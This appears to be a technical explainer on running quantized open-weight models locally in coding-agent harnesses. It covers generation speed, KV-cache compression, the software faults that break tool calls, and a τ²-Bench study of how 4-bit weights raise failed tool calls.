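A smaller file can make a model generate text faster because the hardware has fewer bytes to fetch. Bartlett also tested Ternary Bonsai 2, a 27B model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. Its file is 2.5 times smaller than a 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B, and it generated 78 tokens per second, compared with 42 for the 4-bit model.

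A mixture-of-experts model gets a similar effect by using only part of its weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated 156 to 184 tokens per second on Bartlett's card, about four times as fast as the dense 27B model, although its 4-bit file takes over 20 GB. The bandwidth formula gives a limit of about 500 tokens per second, but with so few weights to fetch, other overheads limit the speed.

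Mixture-of-experts models help most on laptops, which tend to have plenty of memory but little bandwidth. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka reports about 40 tokens per second on a Mac for such models with around 30 billion parameters, and considers that usable for everyday work. In *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra*, Wiggers (2026) measured 91 tokens per second on short code replies with one of Microsoft's newest laptops.

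### Speculative decoding

Another way to speed up generation is to produce several tokens per pass through the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. If the drafter predicts four tokens and the first two are right, the pass yields three tokens in about the time one would normally take. The main model approves or supplies every token, so the text is no worse than it would be without a drafter.

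The drafter can be a separate model or part of the main one. Qwen3.8-27B has a built-in module for multi-token prediction (MTP), which adds to the size of the full release. Foundry Local uses a separate DFlash2 drafter. On Bartlett's RTX 3090, MTP sped up Qwen3.6-27B from 38 to 61–64 tokens per second, and an earlier DFlash drafter sped up Qwen3.5-27B from 34 to 83–93, depending on the task. On the newer RTX 5090, *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports a rise from 82 to 156 tokens per second with a matched 1.4 GB drafter.

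Results for mixture-of-experts models are less consistent. *Tested every llama.cpp speculative-decode mode on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B + RTX 3090* (2026) found in April that no mode beat ordinary decoding. One likely reason is that the guessed tokens need different experts, so checking four tokens means fetching more weights than generating one. But *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE*, a test with newer software on a 16 GB card, reports that MTP sped up a mixture-of-experts model from 94 to 144 tokens per second. On the same card, MTP slowed a dense 27B model. Users can't assume a speedup without testing it on their own machine.

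Agents are well suited to MTP in principle, because much of their output is predictable, such as the JSON around a tool call or code copied from a file. *1.5× Faster Agentic Coding with MTP on Qwen 3.6 27B* simulated chains of tool calls on an RTX 3090 and found a 1.5× speedup. However, the faster setup also used a different model file, a different cache format and a much shorter maximum context, so MTP may not account for all of the speedup.

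Speculative decoding does not speed up prefill. On the MacBook, even a drafter that doubled the writing speed would save only 9 seconds of the 274-second turn in the table.

### Prefix caching

The runtime rarely has to read the whole input again. With prefix caching, it can keep the KV cache from the last turn and read only what the harness has added since. If 22,000 of the 23,000 input tokens are unchanged, the MacBook's wait falls from 256 seconds to 11.

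The method works only up to the first token that differs between the old and new inputs. If a harness puts the current time near the top of its instructions, or shortens an old tool result to save space, the runtime has to reprocess everything after that point. Qwen3.8-27B by default keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation, and Qwen lists better use of the KV cache among the benefits.

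Prefix caching doesn't help with the first turn of a session unless the runtime has kept the harness's instructions from an earlier session. Those instructions and the tool definitions can total many thousands of tokens.

### Nine harnesses on one MacBook

In September 2026 nasutton measured how long users of nine coding harnesses would have to wait on a laptop. Each harness attempted each of eight small Python exercises from the practice site Exercism three times, for a total of 24 runs per harness. Every run used the same one-sentence prompt, and the harnesses ran without requiring approval. All used the 3-bit Qwen3.8-27B on the 24 GB MacBook through the same llama.cpp server, with the same sampling settings and a cache of 32,768 tokens shared among up to four requests. Each run had a 20-minute limit. The times come from the server, not from the harnesses' own reports.

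| Harness | Tools | First-turn prompt (tokens) | First wait | Median later wait | Passed (of 24) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 1 | 1,171 | 12 s | 3.6 s | 11 | 14 |
| pi | 4 | 2,008 | 22 s | 1.3 s | 19 | 7 |
| chad | 5 | 2,563 | 26 s | 0.8 s | 24 | 0 |
| cline | 26 | 5,876 | 64 s | 9.9 s | 17 | 0 |
| codex | 10 | 7,804 | 88 s | 9.6 s | 19 | 5 |
| dsh | 25 | 8,052 | 94 s | 2.2 s | 18 | 0 |
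| goose | 18 | 9,617 | 110 s | 1.0 s | 22 | 3 |
| crush | 26 | 16,263 | 200 s | 1.8 s | 18 | 8 |
| opencode | 10 | 18,046 | 226 s | 4.6 s | 15 | 13 |

(Passes and timeouts overlap. Some runs evidently had a working solution in place when time ran out.)

The first wait is almost proportional to the length of the prompt, which the server processes at 80 to 100 tokens per second. With opencode, the user waits nearly four minutes before the model writes anything, and more than half of the context is already full. On later turns, prefix caching let the server reuse at least 94% of the input with every harness, and the median wait was under ten seconds. One later turn in ten still took about 20 to 50 seconds or more.

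Some harnesses also send their own requests, for example to title the session. Over the 24 runs, crush made 51 of these and opencode made 33. A data centre can handle them alongside the agent's requests, but on a laptop they compete with the agent for the same chip.

Prompt length doesn't explain the timeouts. mini-swe-agent had the shortest prompt and timed out most often, while dsh, whose prompt was seven times as long, never timed out. nasutton asks readers not to treat the pass counts as a ranking, since the exercises are trivial.

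One of the nine harnesses, chad, is nasutton's own. It is built for this model on Apple's chips and was the only one to pass all 24 runs. nasutton discloses the connection and tells readers to treat the results with caution. The prompt lengths and waits are hard to bias because the server measured them the same way for every harness. The choice of test could skew the comparison more easily, since short exercises make the first wait look important, while four minutes at the start of a two-hour session would hardly matter. With its built-in runtime instead of llama.cpp, chad had a first wait of only 5 seconds, but that figure comes from its own log.

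Other sources confirm that prompt sizes differ this much. In *Does Pi Outperform Codex CLI for Local Models?*, Vaughan (2026) puts pi's instructions at under 1,000 tokens and Codex's at about 8,500. Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, uses pi with everything optional removed and a short prompt of his own, according to a comment quoted by Willison (2026). A short prompt doesn't seem to make the agent much better or worse at the work. In *Does your harness*, the Belgian research institute imec ran Qwen3.8-27B on 64 coding tasks with three harnesses. The model solved 33 with Claude Code, 31 with Codex and 28 with pi. imec used a data-centre card, on which a long prompt adds little time.

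### Quantizing the KV cache

The KV cache consists of numbers in blocks, like the weights, and the runtime can round it in the same way. llama.cpp's q8_0 format uses 8.5 bits per number and q4_0 uses 4.5. For Qwen3.8-27B the savings are:

| Cache format | 64K tokens | 262K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.3 GB | 17.2 GB |
| q8_0 | 2.3 GB | 9.1 GB |
| q4_0 | 1.2 GB | 4.8 GB |

The runtime has to round the cache while the agent runs because the cache, unlike the weights, doesn't exist beforehand. Keys and values also need different treatment. Agrawal and Mayer (2026) explain in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* that the outliers among the keys sit in the same few positions for every token, while among the values particular tokens are large throughout. A method called KIVI therefore gives the keys one scale per position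 and the values one scale per token, and it leaves the most recent tokens unrounded. When Agrawal and Mayer compared cache compression methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, 4-bit KIVI kept quality most stable. Their tests used questions and summaries about long documents, with no tool calls.

A tool-calling test of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes closer to what a local agent does. AI-Radar's *Optimizing On-Premise LLMs* summarises the results of 144 benchmark runs, which took about 300 hours of computing on 32 GB cards. The tester combined eight GGUF files of the model with three cache formats, and ran them both with a short context of about 5,000 tokens and with 122,000 tokens of extra text in front. The q8_0 cache scored practically the same as the 16-bit one, and q4_0 scored slightly lower. AI-Radar cautions that single measurements were noisy, and it gives no figure for the loss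 from q4_0.

*UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) tested whole programming tasks, though on AMD's data-centre hardware and with much larger models. Agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, each of which involves fixing a reported bug in a real software project, and the paper reports how many they solved with each cache format. The two 4-bit formats were a version of the earlier TurboQuant method and the paper's own UltraQuant, which is faster on AMD's chips.

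| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit (TurboQuant) | 4-bit (UltraQuant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 21 | 27 | 24 |

With 100 tasks, a difference of three or four tasks can easily be chance. The 8-bit cache did worst on Qwen3-235B even though it rounds least, which also points to noise. The results rule out a collapse at four bits but not a loss of a few percentage points. On a test of finding facts in long texts, UltraQuant lowered MiniMax M2.5's score from 74 to 67 but did not change the score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the damage depends on the model. As a precaution, the team also kept the cache of the first and last two attention layers in 16 bits, which selecting q4_0 alone does not do.

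A smaller cache isn't always faster, because the chip has to convert the numbers back before using them. In *Qwen3.6 GGUF Smoke Tests* (2026), a 27B model wrote 49 tokens per second with a q8_0 cache but only 25 with a TurboQuant cache in one version of llama.cpp. Another version had earlier reached 56 with TurboQuant on the same model family, so the slowdown probably came from the code rather than the format. Poor code matters more as the context grows. In the test on the 16 GB card, a mixture-of-experts model without MTP slowed from 94 to 46 tokens per second beyond 80,000 tokens with a q4_0 cache, but from 89 to 25 with TurboQuant.

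On this evidence, q8_0 is a safe default, and q4_0 is a reasonable choice when the context would not otherwise fit. But in the test that AI-Radar describes, the 122,000 extra tokens of context lowered the tool-calling score by almost 10 points on average, far more than either compressed cache format did.

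## Failed tool calls: the model or the software around it

When a local agent keeps failing at tool calls, the cause may be a defect in any of the several programs that a call passes through between the model and the tool. Such a defect can produce the same symptoms as a model that is too small or too heavily quantized, which is what the user is likely to suspect.

### Types of failure

The two weather tools from the earlier example, `get_temperature` and `get_conditions`, are enough to show the main ways a call can fail. Each takes one argument, `city`.

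| Failure | Example | Can the harness detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed syntax | The model leaves out a closing brace, so the call is not valid JSON. | Yes |
| Nonexistent tool | The model calls `get_forecast`. | Yes |
| Wrong arguments | The model passes `town` instead of `city`, or "Paris" when the user asked about London. | `town` yes, "Paris" no |
| Unneeded call | The user says thank you, and the model requests the temperature again. | No |
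| Missing call | The model answers "15°C" without looking it up. | No |
| Endless repetition | The model receives the reading for London and requests it again, over and over. | Yes, by counting |

If the harness detects a failure, it can return an error message so that the model can try again. *Viability of local models for coding*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, reports that tool calls often failed in tests of 4-bit models in the harnesses OpenCode and Pi, but the models could usually recover. Undetected failures are worse. If the model requests the weather in Paris when the user asked about another city, the tool returns a valid result, and no error prompts the model to try again.

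The tool-call error rate is the share of an agent's calls that fail, so it doesn't count calls the agent should have made but didn't. An agent that guesses instead of using its tools can therefore have a low error rate.

### From tokens to execution

The harness sends the runtime a list of messages and tool descriptions, but the model takes a single sequence of tokens as input. A chat template, a short script that comes with the model, merges them into the layout used in the model's training, with special markers between the parts. If the template drops the tool descriptions, the model receives no information about which tools exist.

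The model's output then needs translating in the other direction. As Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, explains, each model family learns its own notation for tool calls. Gemma 4 writes something like `call:get_temperature{city:London}` between two markers, while gpt-oss uses a format called harmony. A parser in the runtime has to recognise the notation and move the call into a standard field named `tool_calls`. Most harnesses look only at that field. Slightly simplified, the same call looks like this with a working parser and without one:

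```json
{"content": null, "tool_calls": [{"name": "get_temperature", "arguments": {"city": "London"}}]}
{"content": "call:get_temperature{city:London}", "tool_calls": null}
```

In the second line the model has chosen the right tool and the right city, but the harness treats the call as an ordinary reply and runs nothing. Wilson writes for LiveKit, a company that makes software for voice agents, and describes agents that read such calls aloud to customers. (LiveKit also sells hosted models with working parsers, so it has an interest in the diagnosis.)

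Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the answer. In vLLM, the user has to choose both parsers to suit the model. If the user chooses wrongly, the agent may converse normally but never call a tool.

Once the call is in the right field, the harness should check it against the tool's schema, which lists the permitted arguments and their types. This check catches errors such as `town`. The harness then runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model through the chat template. A defect in the template can lose the result.

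### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls instead of catching them afterwards. The runtime turns the tool schemas into a grammar, a set of rules for what a valid call looks like. Before it picks each token, it sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(v) = p(v) / (total probability of all permitted tokens)

Suppose the model has written `{"name": "get_` and the next token completes the tool's name. The model gives "forecast" a 60% probability, "temperature" 25% and "conditions" 15%, but there is no `get_forecast` tool. Without a grammar, the most likely result is a call to that missing tool. A grammar that allows only existing tool names reduces "forecast" to zero, which raises "temperature" to 62.5% and "conditions" to 37.5%.

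A correctly enforced grammar guarantees valid syntax, an existing tool and arguments of the right type, unless the output hits a length limit partway through. It doesn't guarantee that the call is the right one. If the user asked about tomorrow's weather, neither of the two remaining tools will help. Without the grammar, the harness would have returned an error for `get_forecast`, and the model might then have told the user that it had no forecasts. With it, the agent gets today's temperature and no sign that anything went wrong.

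A grammar also doesn't determine when a tool call is appropriate. If it forces a call every time, the model can't reply with a question when the user has left out a detail. If it applies only once the model has started a call, the model can still make a needless call or fail to make a necessary one. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes results from ACEBench, a benchmark with separate scores for requests that lack necessary information and requests that no available tool can handle.

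| Model | Incomplete requests | Irrelevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32% | 90% |
| Magistral Small 24B | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 74% |

The smallest open-weight model handled incomplete requests best, so this kind of reliability doesn't simply increase with size.

### Defects in runtimes, templates and files

theorydelta's *LocalAGI's 50% Tool-Call Failure Rate Is an Infrastructure Bug* (2026) collects bug reports about the runtime LocalAI and LocalAGI, a harness built on it. One user found that tools ran successfully according to the server's log, yet 50–70% of the responses arrived as errors. This happened with three different models. Tools that take no arguments, such as one that lists reminders, almost never worked until someone added a dummy argument. In another case, two parsers processed the same output independently, so a single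 call arrived more than once.

LocalAI's constrained decoding also had a bug. When a harness required a call to a particular tool, the runtime silently ignored the requirement and let the model write ordinary text.

With Gemma 4, LocalAI ran the tool but returned an empty list of calls, and the software retried five times before giving up. If each retry runs the tool again, this is harmless when the tool reads a temperature, but a tool that sends email would send the same message several times. The 50% in the title is what theorydelta calls a worst-case combination of separate bugs, not a measured rate. Most of the bug reports came from hobbyists and developers, and some of the bugs may since have been fixed.

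Template defects can look like damage from quantization. When Unsloth tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model far too large for consumer hardware, some low-bit files produced badly formatted reasoning. This happened because llama.cpp's template engine did not accept a text-splitting command in the chat template. The same problem stopped some other uploaders' low-bit files from working at all, and a tester could easily have blamed the quantization.

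Sometimes the model file is faulty. *Quantization Insights* reports that one of Unsloth's 4-bit formats used the wrong number format for the attention weights. A coding score fell from 10 out of 10 to 8, then returned to 10 after a fix in February 2026. The fix changed neither the model nor the nominal number of bits.

Reasoning can also cause failures. In *Benchmark*, a test of six local models posted on Hugging Face's forum, the Qwen3 reasoning models returned empty replies to every coding prompt of one kind until the tester switched reasoning off. In Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026), turning reasoning off with a command in the instructions got two Qwen3 models working in the coding harness Aider. The same command had no effect on Qwen3.5, and its 27B version, slightly too big for the tester's 16 GB card, ran out of time before writing any code.

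Different groups develop the components between the user's request and the result. Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, warned in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that what users see is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way".

### Input that goes missing

A runtime can also cut off part of the model's input. Ollama used to limit the context to 2,048 tokens by default, according to its *FAQ*. Its newer defaults, listed in *Context length*, are about 4,000 tokens with less than 24 GB of graphics memory, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GB, and 256,000 above that. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 for agents and coding tools, so its defaults are too low for agents on most consumer hardware. Six of the nine harnesses that nasutton measured send more than 4,096 tokens on the first turn.

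FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains that when the input is too long, Ollama silently drops the oldest messages, keeping the harness's instructions where possible. In an agent's conversation, the oldest message after those instructions is usually the task. *Optimizing Local LLM Context for Agentic Coding with Ollama and OpenCode* (2026) lists the symptoms: the model writes a fragment of JSON and stops, repeats the same suggestion, or replies that the user hasn't given it a task. Someone who saw only the output would probably blame the model rather than the truncation.

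Other runtimes handle this better. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* shows an explicit error reporting that a request of 8,860 tokens exceeds the available 8,192.

Raising the context limit in the harness may not be enough. *Qwen-Code* (2026) reports that Ollama ignores the requested context length when the harness uses the OpenAI-style interface, which most harnesses use. Saving a copy of the model with the larger limit built in fixes this. In AkitaOnRails' *Testing Open Source and Commercial LLMs* (2026), Ollama accepted a request for 131,072 tokens and then returned to its default partway through the run.

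### How much the settings change the score

Even bug-free software involves choices that affect the results. Liu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used tool-calling benchmark. They kept the weights fixed and changed one part of the setup at a time, such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during text generation. The table shows the effects on multi-turn tasks.

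| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | up to about 3 points either way |
| History as separate messages, not one block of text | +6 to 8 points |
| Earlier reasoning kept in the conversation | +2 to 5 points (Qwen3 models) |
| More detailed instructions | from 22.7% to 37.2% (Qwen3-4B) |

The seed hardly mattered for single requests. In longer conversations, one different call early on can change everything that follows.

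The new instructions included stopping when the task was complete, asking for missing information, and reading error messages before retrying. Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra length alone could explain the gain by repeating the default instructions twice. This gave 23.6%, so length alone could not explain it. However, the new instructions also require function calls to be written as JSON between tags instead of in square brackets. JSON between tags is Qwen3's own format, so part of the gain may come from using a familiar notation.

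Any comparison between a 4-bit model and its original therefore has to use the same template, instructions and treatment of reasoning for both, and repeat the runs. Otherwise, a difference of several points could come from the setup.

The choice of runtime can matter as much. In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, Schwartz (2026) ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 500 coding tasks. It solved 46.0% under vLLM but only 36.2% from a BF16 file in the GGUF format. That file is unquantized, so quantization can't explain the lower score. A five-bit version scored slightly higher, at 38.8%. More than half of the BF16 runs hit the time limit, and the quantized versions timed out much less often, so their advantage probably came from speed.

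### The Aider test of November 2024

Aider's developer, Paul Gauthier, published a test in November 2024 that seemed to show severe damage from 4-bit weights. Aider has the model write its changes to a file in a prescribed text format, which Aider then parses and applies. The format differs from a JSON tool call, but it can fail in the same ways. Willison (2024), in *Quantization matters*, reported these scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

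| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original BF16 weights | 71.4% |
| 16-bit version in Ollama (66 GB) | 71.4% |
| Q4_K_M version in Ollama (20 GB) | 53.4% |

The 18-point drop is surprisingly large, since even plain rounding to four bits lowered scores by less than two points on the short tests by Jiang and colleagues. Ollama's context limit, then 2,048 tokens, is an obvious possible cause. In January 2025 Gauthier called it a "harsh foot-gun" on Hacker News, because users did not know that most of their data never reached the model. By then he had made Aider request at least 8,000 tokens, and he added a warning for conversations that exceeded the limit. Even Willison, an experienced user, had thought that the setting limited the output.

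But the 16-bit version also ran in Ollama and matched the original weights, so the default context limit can explain the 4-bit drop only if the two runs had different settings. Willison's report gives no context length for either run, so the three scores don't show how many of the 18 points came from runtime settings and how many from rounding. Running the same 4-bit file again with a known, sufficient context would separate the two.

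It would also help to know how often the model got the edit format wrong, because a model that writes correct code in the wrong format needs a different fix from one that writes bad code. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes a later version of the benchmark that reports the rate of format errors separately from the share of exercises solved.

### Finding the fault

A user can narrow down the cause by checking the cheapest explanations first.

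1. **Repeat the task.** In the Hugging Face forum test, one small model scored 4 out of 22 on one run and 19 on another with the same sampling settings. A single failure says little about the model or the software.
2. **Check the length of the input.** Runtimes usually report how many tokens they processed. If the number stops growing at the context limit, or is far below what the harness sent, the model isn't receiving the whole conversation.
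3. **Bypass the harness.** Wilson suggests sending the runtime one request with one tool and a question that clearly requires it. If the call arrives in `tool_calls`, the parser works for that case, and the harness is the next suspect. If the call arrives as ordinary text, the parser is at fault, and rewording the instructions won't help. If there is no call at all, the user should look at the prompt after the template has processed it, to see whether it contains the tool.
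4. **Change one setting at a time.** Switching off reasoning tests for a missing reasoning parser. Turning off streaming, in which the runtime sends its output piece by piece, tests for duplicated calls like those in LocalAI.
5. **Swap the runtime, then the file.** If the failure disappears when the same file runs in another runtime, the software was responsible. If it persists, the user can try another uploader's file with the same number of bits, which would reveal a faulty file, and then a Q8_0 version. A failure that occurs in every 4-bit file but not at eight bits points to quantization. One that remains at eight bits is more likely a limitation of the model itself.

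The Q8_0 version of a 27B model takes about 29 GB, more than a 24 GB card can hold. The runtime can keep part of it in the computer's main memory, which is too slow for daily work but fast enough to repeat a few failed calls.

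## What four-bit weights do to tool calls

Researchers often call 4-bit quantization nearly lossless, and that is about right on short tests like those of Jiang and colleagues. These tests ask one question at a time, while an agent has to recover from its own errors, so Jang and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit agents on whole conversations. The agents completed about as many tasks at four bits as at 16, but one of them made two and a half times as many failed tool calls at four bits.

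### A benchmark with a simulated customer

In the *τ²-Bench* benchmark (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent works in customer service, with a policy document to follow and tools that read or change the company's database. A second language model plays the customer from a script. In the retail domain, where customers want to exchange or return goods, only the agent has tools.

In the telecom domain, the agent has 13 tools, and the customer has 30 that act on a simulated phone. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's account, for example, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or check whether the phone can send picture messages. The agent has to ask for these things in words. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the problem is gone, for instance whether the phone has service. The telecom score depends only on this final state.

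The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed 50 telecom conversations by hand and found customer errors in 16% of them, including 6% where the error made the task impossible. In retail the figures were 40% and 12%. They used GPT-4.1 as the customer, while Jang and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits, so the error rates may differ. Since every agent faced the same simulated customer, the customer's errors should add noise to the comparison without favouring either precision.

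Jang and colleagues tested four models in both retail and telecom and two older Qwen3.5 models in telecom only, which makes ten combinations of model and domain. Each domain has 114 tasks, and each agent attempted every task four times, for 456 episodes per combination at each precision. The 4-bit versions used AWQ. In telecom, the failed calls in the table are calls to a tool not on the agent's list. In retail, they are calls that refer to a customer or order the system can't find.

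| Domain | Model | Task score, 16-bit | Task score, 4-bit | Failed calls, 16-bit | Failed calls, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemma-4-31B | 47.5% | 52.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Retail | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8% | 47.6% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Retail | Qwen3.6-27B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Retail | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Telecom | Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
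| Telecom | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Telecom | Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Telecom | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Telecom | Qwen3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Telecom | Qwen3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

None of the ten changes in task score is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and five are increases. Just repeating one 16-bit run shifted the average by about 1.5 points. In seven of the ten combinations, the data rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction. The other three, all with Gemma 4 models, are too noisy to rule out a larger loss.

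The share of calls that failed changed significantly in two combinations. For Qwen3.5-27B, it rose slightly from a very low level. For Gemma-4-31B in telecom, it rose from one in five to more than one in three. Gemma also made more calls per episode, so its calls to missing tools rose from 649 to 1,646. At eight bits, Gemma's failure rate was 17.0%, no worse than the original model's, so the increase came between eight bits and four.

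Gemma-4-31B confused its own role with the customer's and often called the customer's tools. Of the 24 tool names it used wrongly, 23 are tools on the customer's phone. The most common was `can_send_mms`, which the 16-bit agent called 148 times and the 4-bit agent 484 times.

One pair of episodes shows how this can make an agent fail a task. A customer travelling abroad couldn't send picture messages. The 4-bit agent called `can_send_mms`, one of the customer's tools, four times in a row and got the same error each time. Then it asked the customer to run some checks, worked out correctly that the phone was on an outdated network, and had the customer change the setting. When messages still failed, it called another of the customer's tools, `check_apn_settings`, six times in a row. The benchmark ended the episode after these ten failed calls. The 16-bit agent reached the same diagnosis, but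 it also enabled roaming on the account and left the phone's tools to the customer, and it solved the task.

### The error budget

An error budget is the number of failed tool calls a benchmark or deployment allows before ending the task. τ²-bench as run here allows ten. Gemma-4-31B averaged 1.45 failed calls per telecom episode at 16 bits and 3.64 at four bits, so most episodes stayed well within the limit at either precision. The agent recovered from a failure 55% of the time at both precisions. It needed more turns to recover at four bits, but it usually had enough turns available.

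The number of episodes that used up the whole budget rose from 5 to 46. Those 41 extra episodes are 9% of the total, but the score fell by only 1.3 points, so the agent would probably have failed many of them anyway.

To find out how much the limit matters, Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with smaller budgets. For a budget of K, they counted an episode as a success only if the agent solved the task with at most K failed calls:

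S(K) = successful episodes with at most K failed calls / all episodes

For Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit scores is 1.3 points with ten tolerated errors, 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. Lowering the error limit from ten to two reduces the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25.

These figures come from the logs of the existing runs. Nobody reran the benchmark with a smaller budget, which the paper calls the decisive version of the test. An agent that doesn't know its limit should behave the same way until it reaches that limit, so a rerun would probably give similar results. A more serious weakness is that only one of the ten combinations shows the effect. In the other nine, the gap widened by at most 0.2 points, which fits the explanation because quantization had added few failed calls there.

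The equal recovery rates may not hold for other agents either. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, made tools fail temporarily and compared how often 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models still finished the task. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery rate 50 percentage points lower than the 4-bit version's with one prompt and 35 points higher with another. Both figures come from the same ten tasks, on models from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in newer agents. But they show that a recovery rate measured with one prompt can't be assumed for another.

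Hu also found that the harness could reverse a result. With one prompt, 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B beat the 4-bit version by 28 points when the harness accepted an unevaluated expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" as an answer, but lost by 15 when the harness required a plain number and strict JSON.

### Why existing errors multiply

Jang and colleagues explain the pattern with the margins of the model's decisions. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. If z₁ is the logit of the right token and z₂ that of its closest competitor, the margin is

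m = z₁ − z₂

A positive margin means that the right token wins. Quantization changes the weights slightly and so shifts the margin by some amount η, which is positive about as often as negative. The agents in this test always took the most probable token, so the decision changes only if η pushes the margin across zero. If the shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability of that is

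P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose σ is 1 and the telecom agent can either ask the customer to test picture messages or call `can_send_mms` itself. The table shows the calculation for one close decision and one clear one.

| | Close decision | Clear decision |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of asking the customer | 60% | 98% |
| Probability of calling the tool | 40% | 2% |
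| Margin | 0.41 | 3.89 |
| Chance that quantization flips the decision | 34% | 0.005% |

The close decision flips about one time in three, while the clear one flips about once in 20,000. Any errors that quantization introduces will therefore be almost entirely in decisions where the original model was already close to making the same error.

Noise can correct wrong decisions too, but it increases errors overall because a reasonably good model has more right decisions to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model makes 100 close decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, each with a margin of 0.41 in favor of the choice it made. Quantization flips 34% of each group, so 27 right decisions become wrong and 7 wrong ones become right, which doubles the number of errors from 20 to 40. If 50 decisions were right and 50 wrong, the number of errors would not change.

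The same reasoning explains why new kinds of error are rare. When a close decision flips, the model picks the runner-up, which the original model usually also picked now and then. It still almost never picks a tool with a much lower logit. Of the 1,646 calls to missing tools that Gemma-4-31B made at four bits, only 3 (0.18%) named a tool that it had never wrongly called at 16 bits. The relative frequency of each name also hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two precisions.

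### How well the margin account holds up

Jang and colleagues could not measure the margins directly because the logs of these runs contain no token probabilities. They did find that the 4-bit agent's error rate was 1.3 to 2 times the original's at every stage of the episode. This counts against a rival explanation, that a quantized model gradually loses track of its instructions as the conversation grows, because the extra errors would then be concentrated late in the episode.

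Direct measurements exist for reward models, which score answers so that other software can pick the better one. Here, the margin is the difference between two answers' scores. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compared 4-bit reward models with their 16-bit originals. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin of less than 2σ. One model's benchmark accuracy barely moved, from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 119 of its 2,985 decisions had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

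The bell-curve formula is approximate. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations. For ordinary language models that judge which of two answers is better, it sometimes predicted too few, because some decisions flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ. In the worst case, it predicted that 24% of decisions would change, and 38% did. An agent is more like such a judge than like a reward model, so clear decisions may flip more often than the 0.005% in the table. Shewale and colleagues also found that wrong decisions flipped 1.5 to 3 times as often as right ones. If they flipped twice as often in the example above, the errors would rise from 20 to 34 rather than to 40.

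Two other studies are consistent with the idea that quantization changes a model's output most where the original model is uncertain. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that quantized models change their answers to multiple-choice questions mostly when the best and second-best options are close. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, the divergence between the quantized and original models on maths problems had a correlation of 0.92 with the original's uncertainty about the next token.

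Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the mixture-of-experts model, is the hardest case for any simple version of the account. At 16 bits it called missing telecom tools in 19.3% of its calls, about as often as Gemma-4-31B. At four bits the number of such calls rose by only 5%, from 841 to 882. An existing weakness is therefore not enough to cause the damage. The margins could explain the difference. If the wrong tool leads by a wide margin, the noise doesn't change the model's choice, and if the model's close decisions are evenly split between right and wrong, the changes cancel out. Without the margins, though, this explanation is a guess made after the fact.

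The results for individual tasks also fit poorly with the idea that a high error rate indicates many close decisions. Gemma-4-31B's error rate rose by about 18 points whether the task had started with a low, medium or high rate. If the idea were right, the rate should have risen most on the tasks where it was already high.

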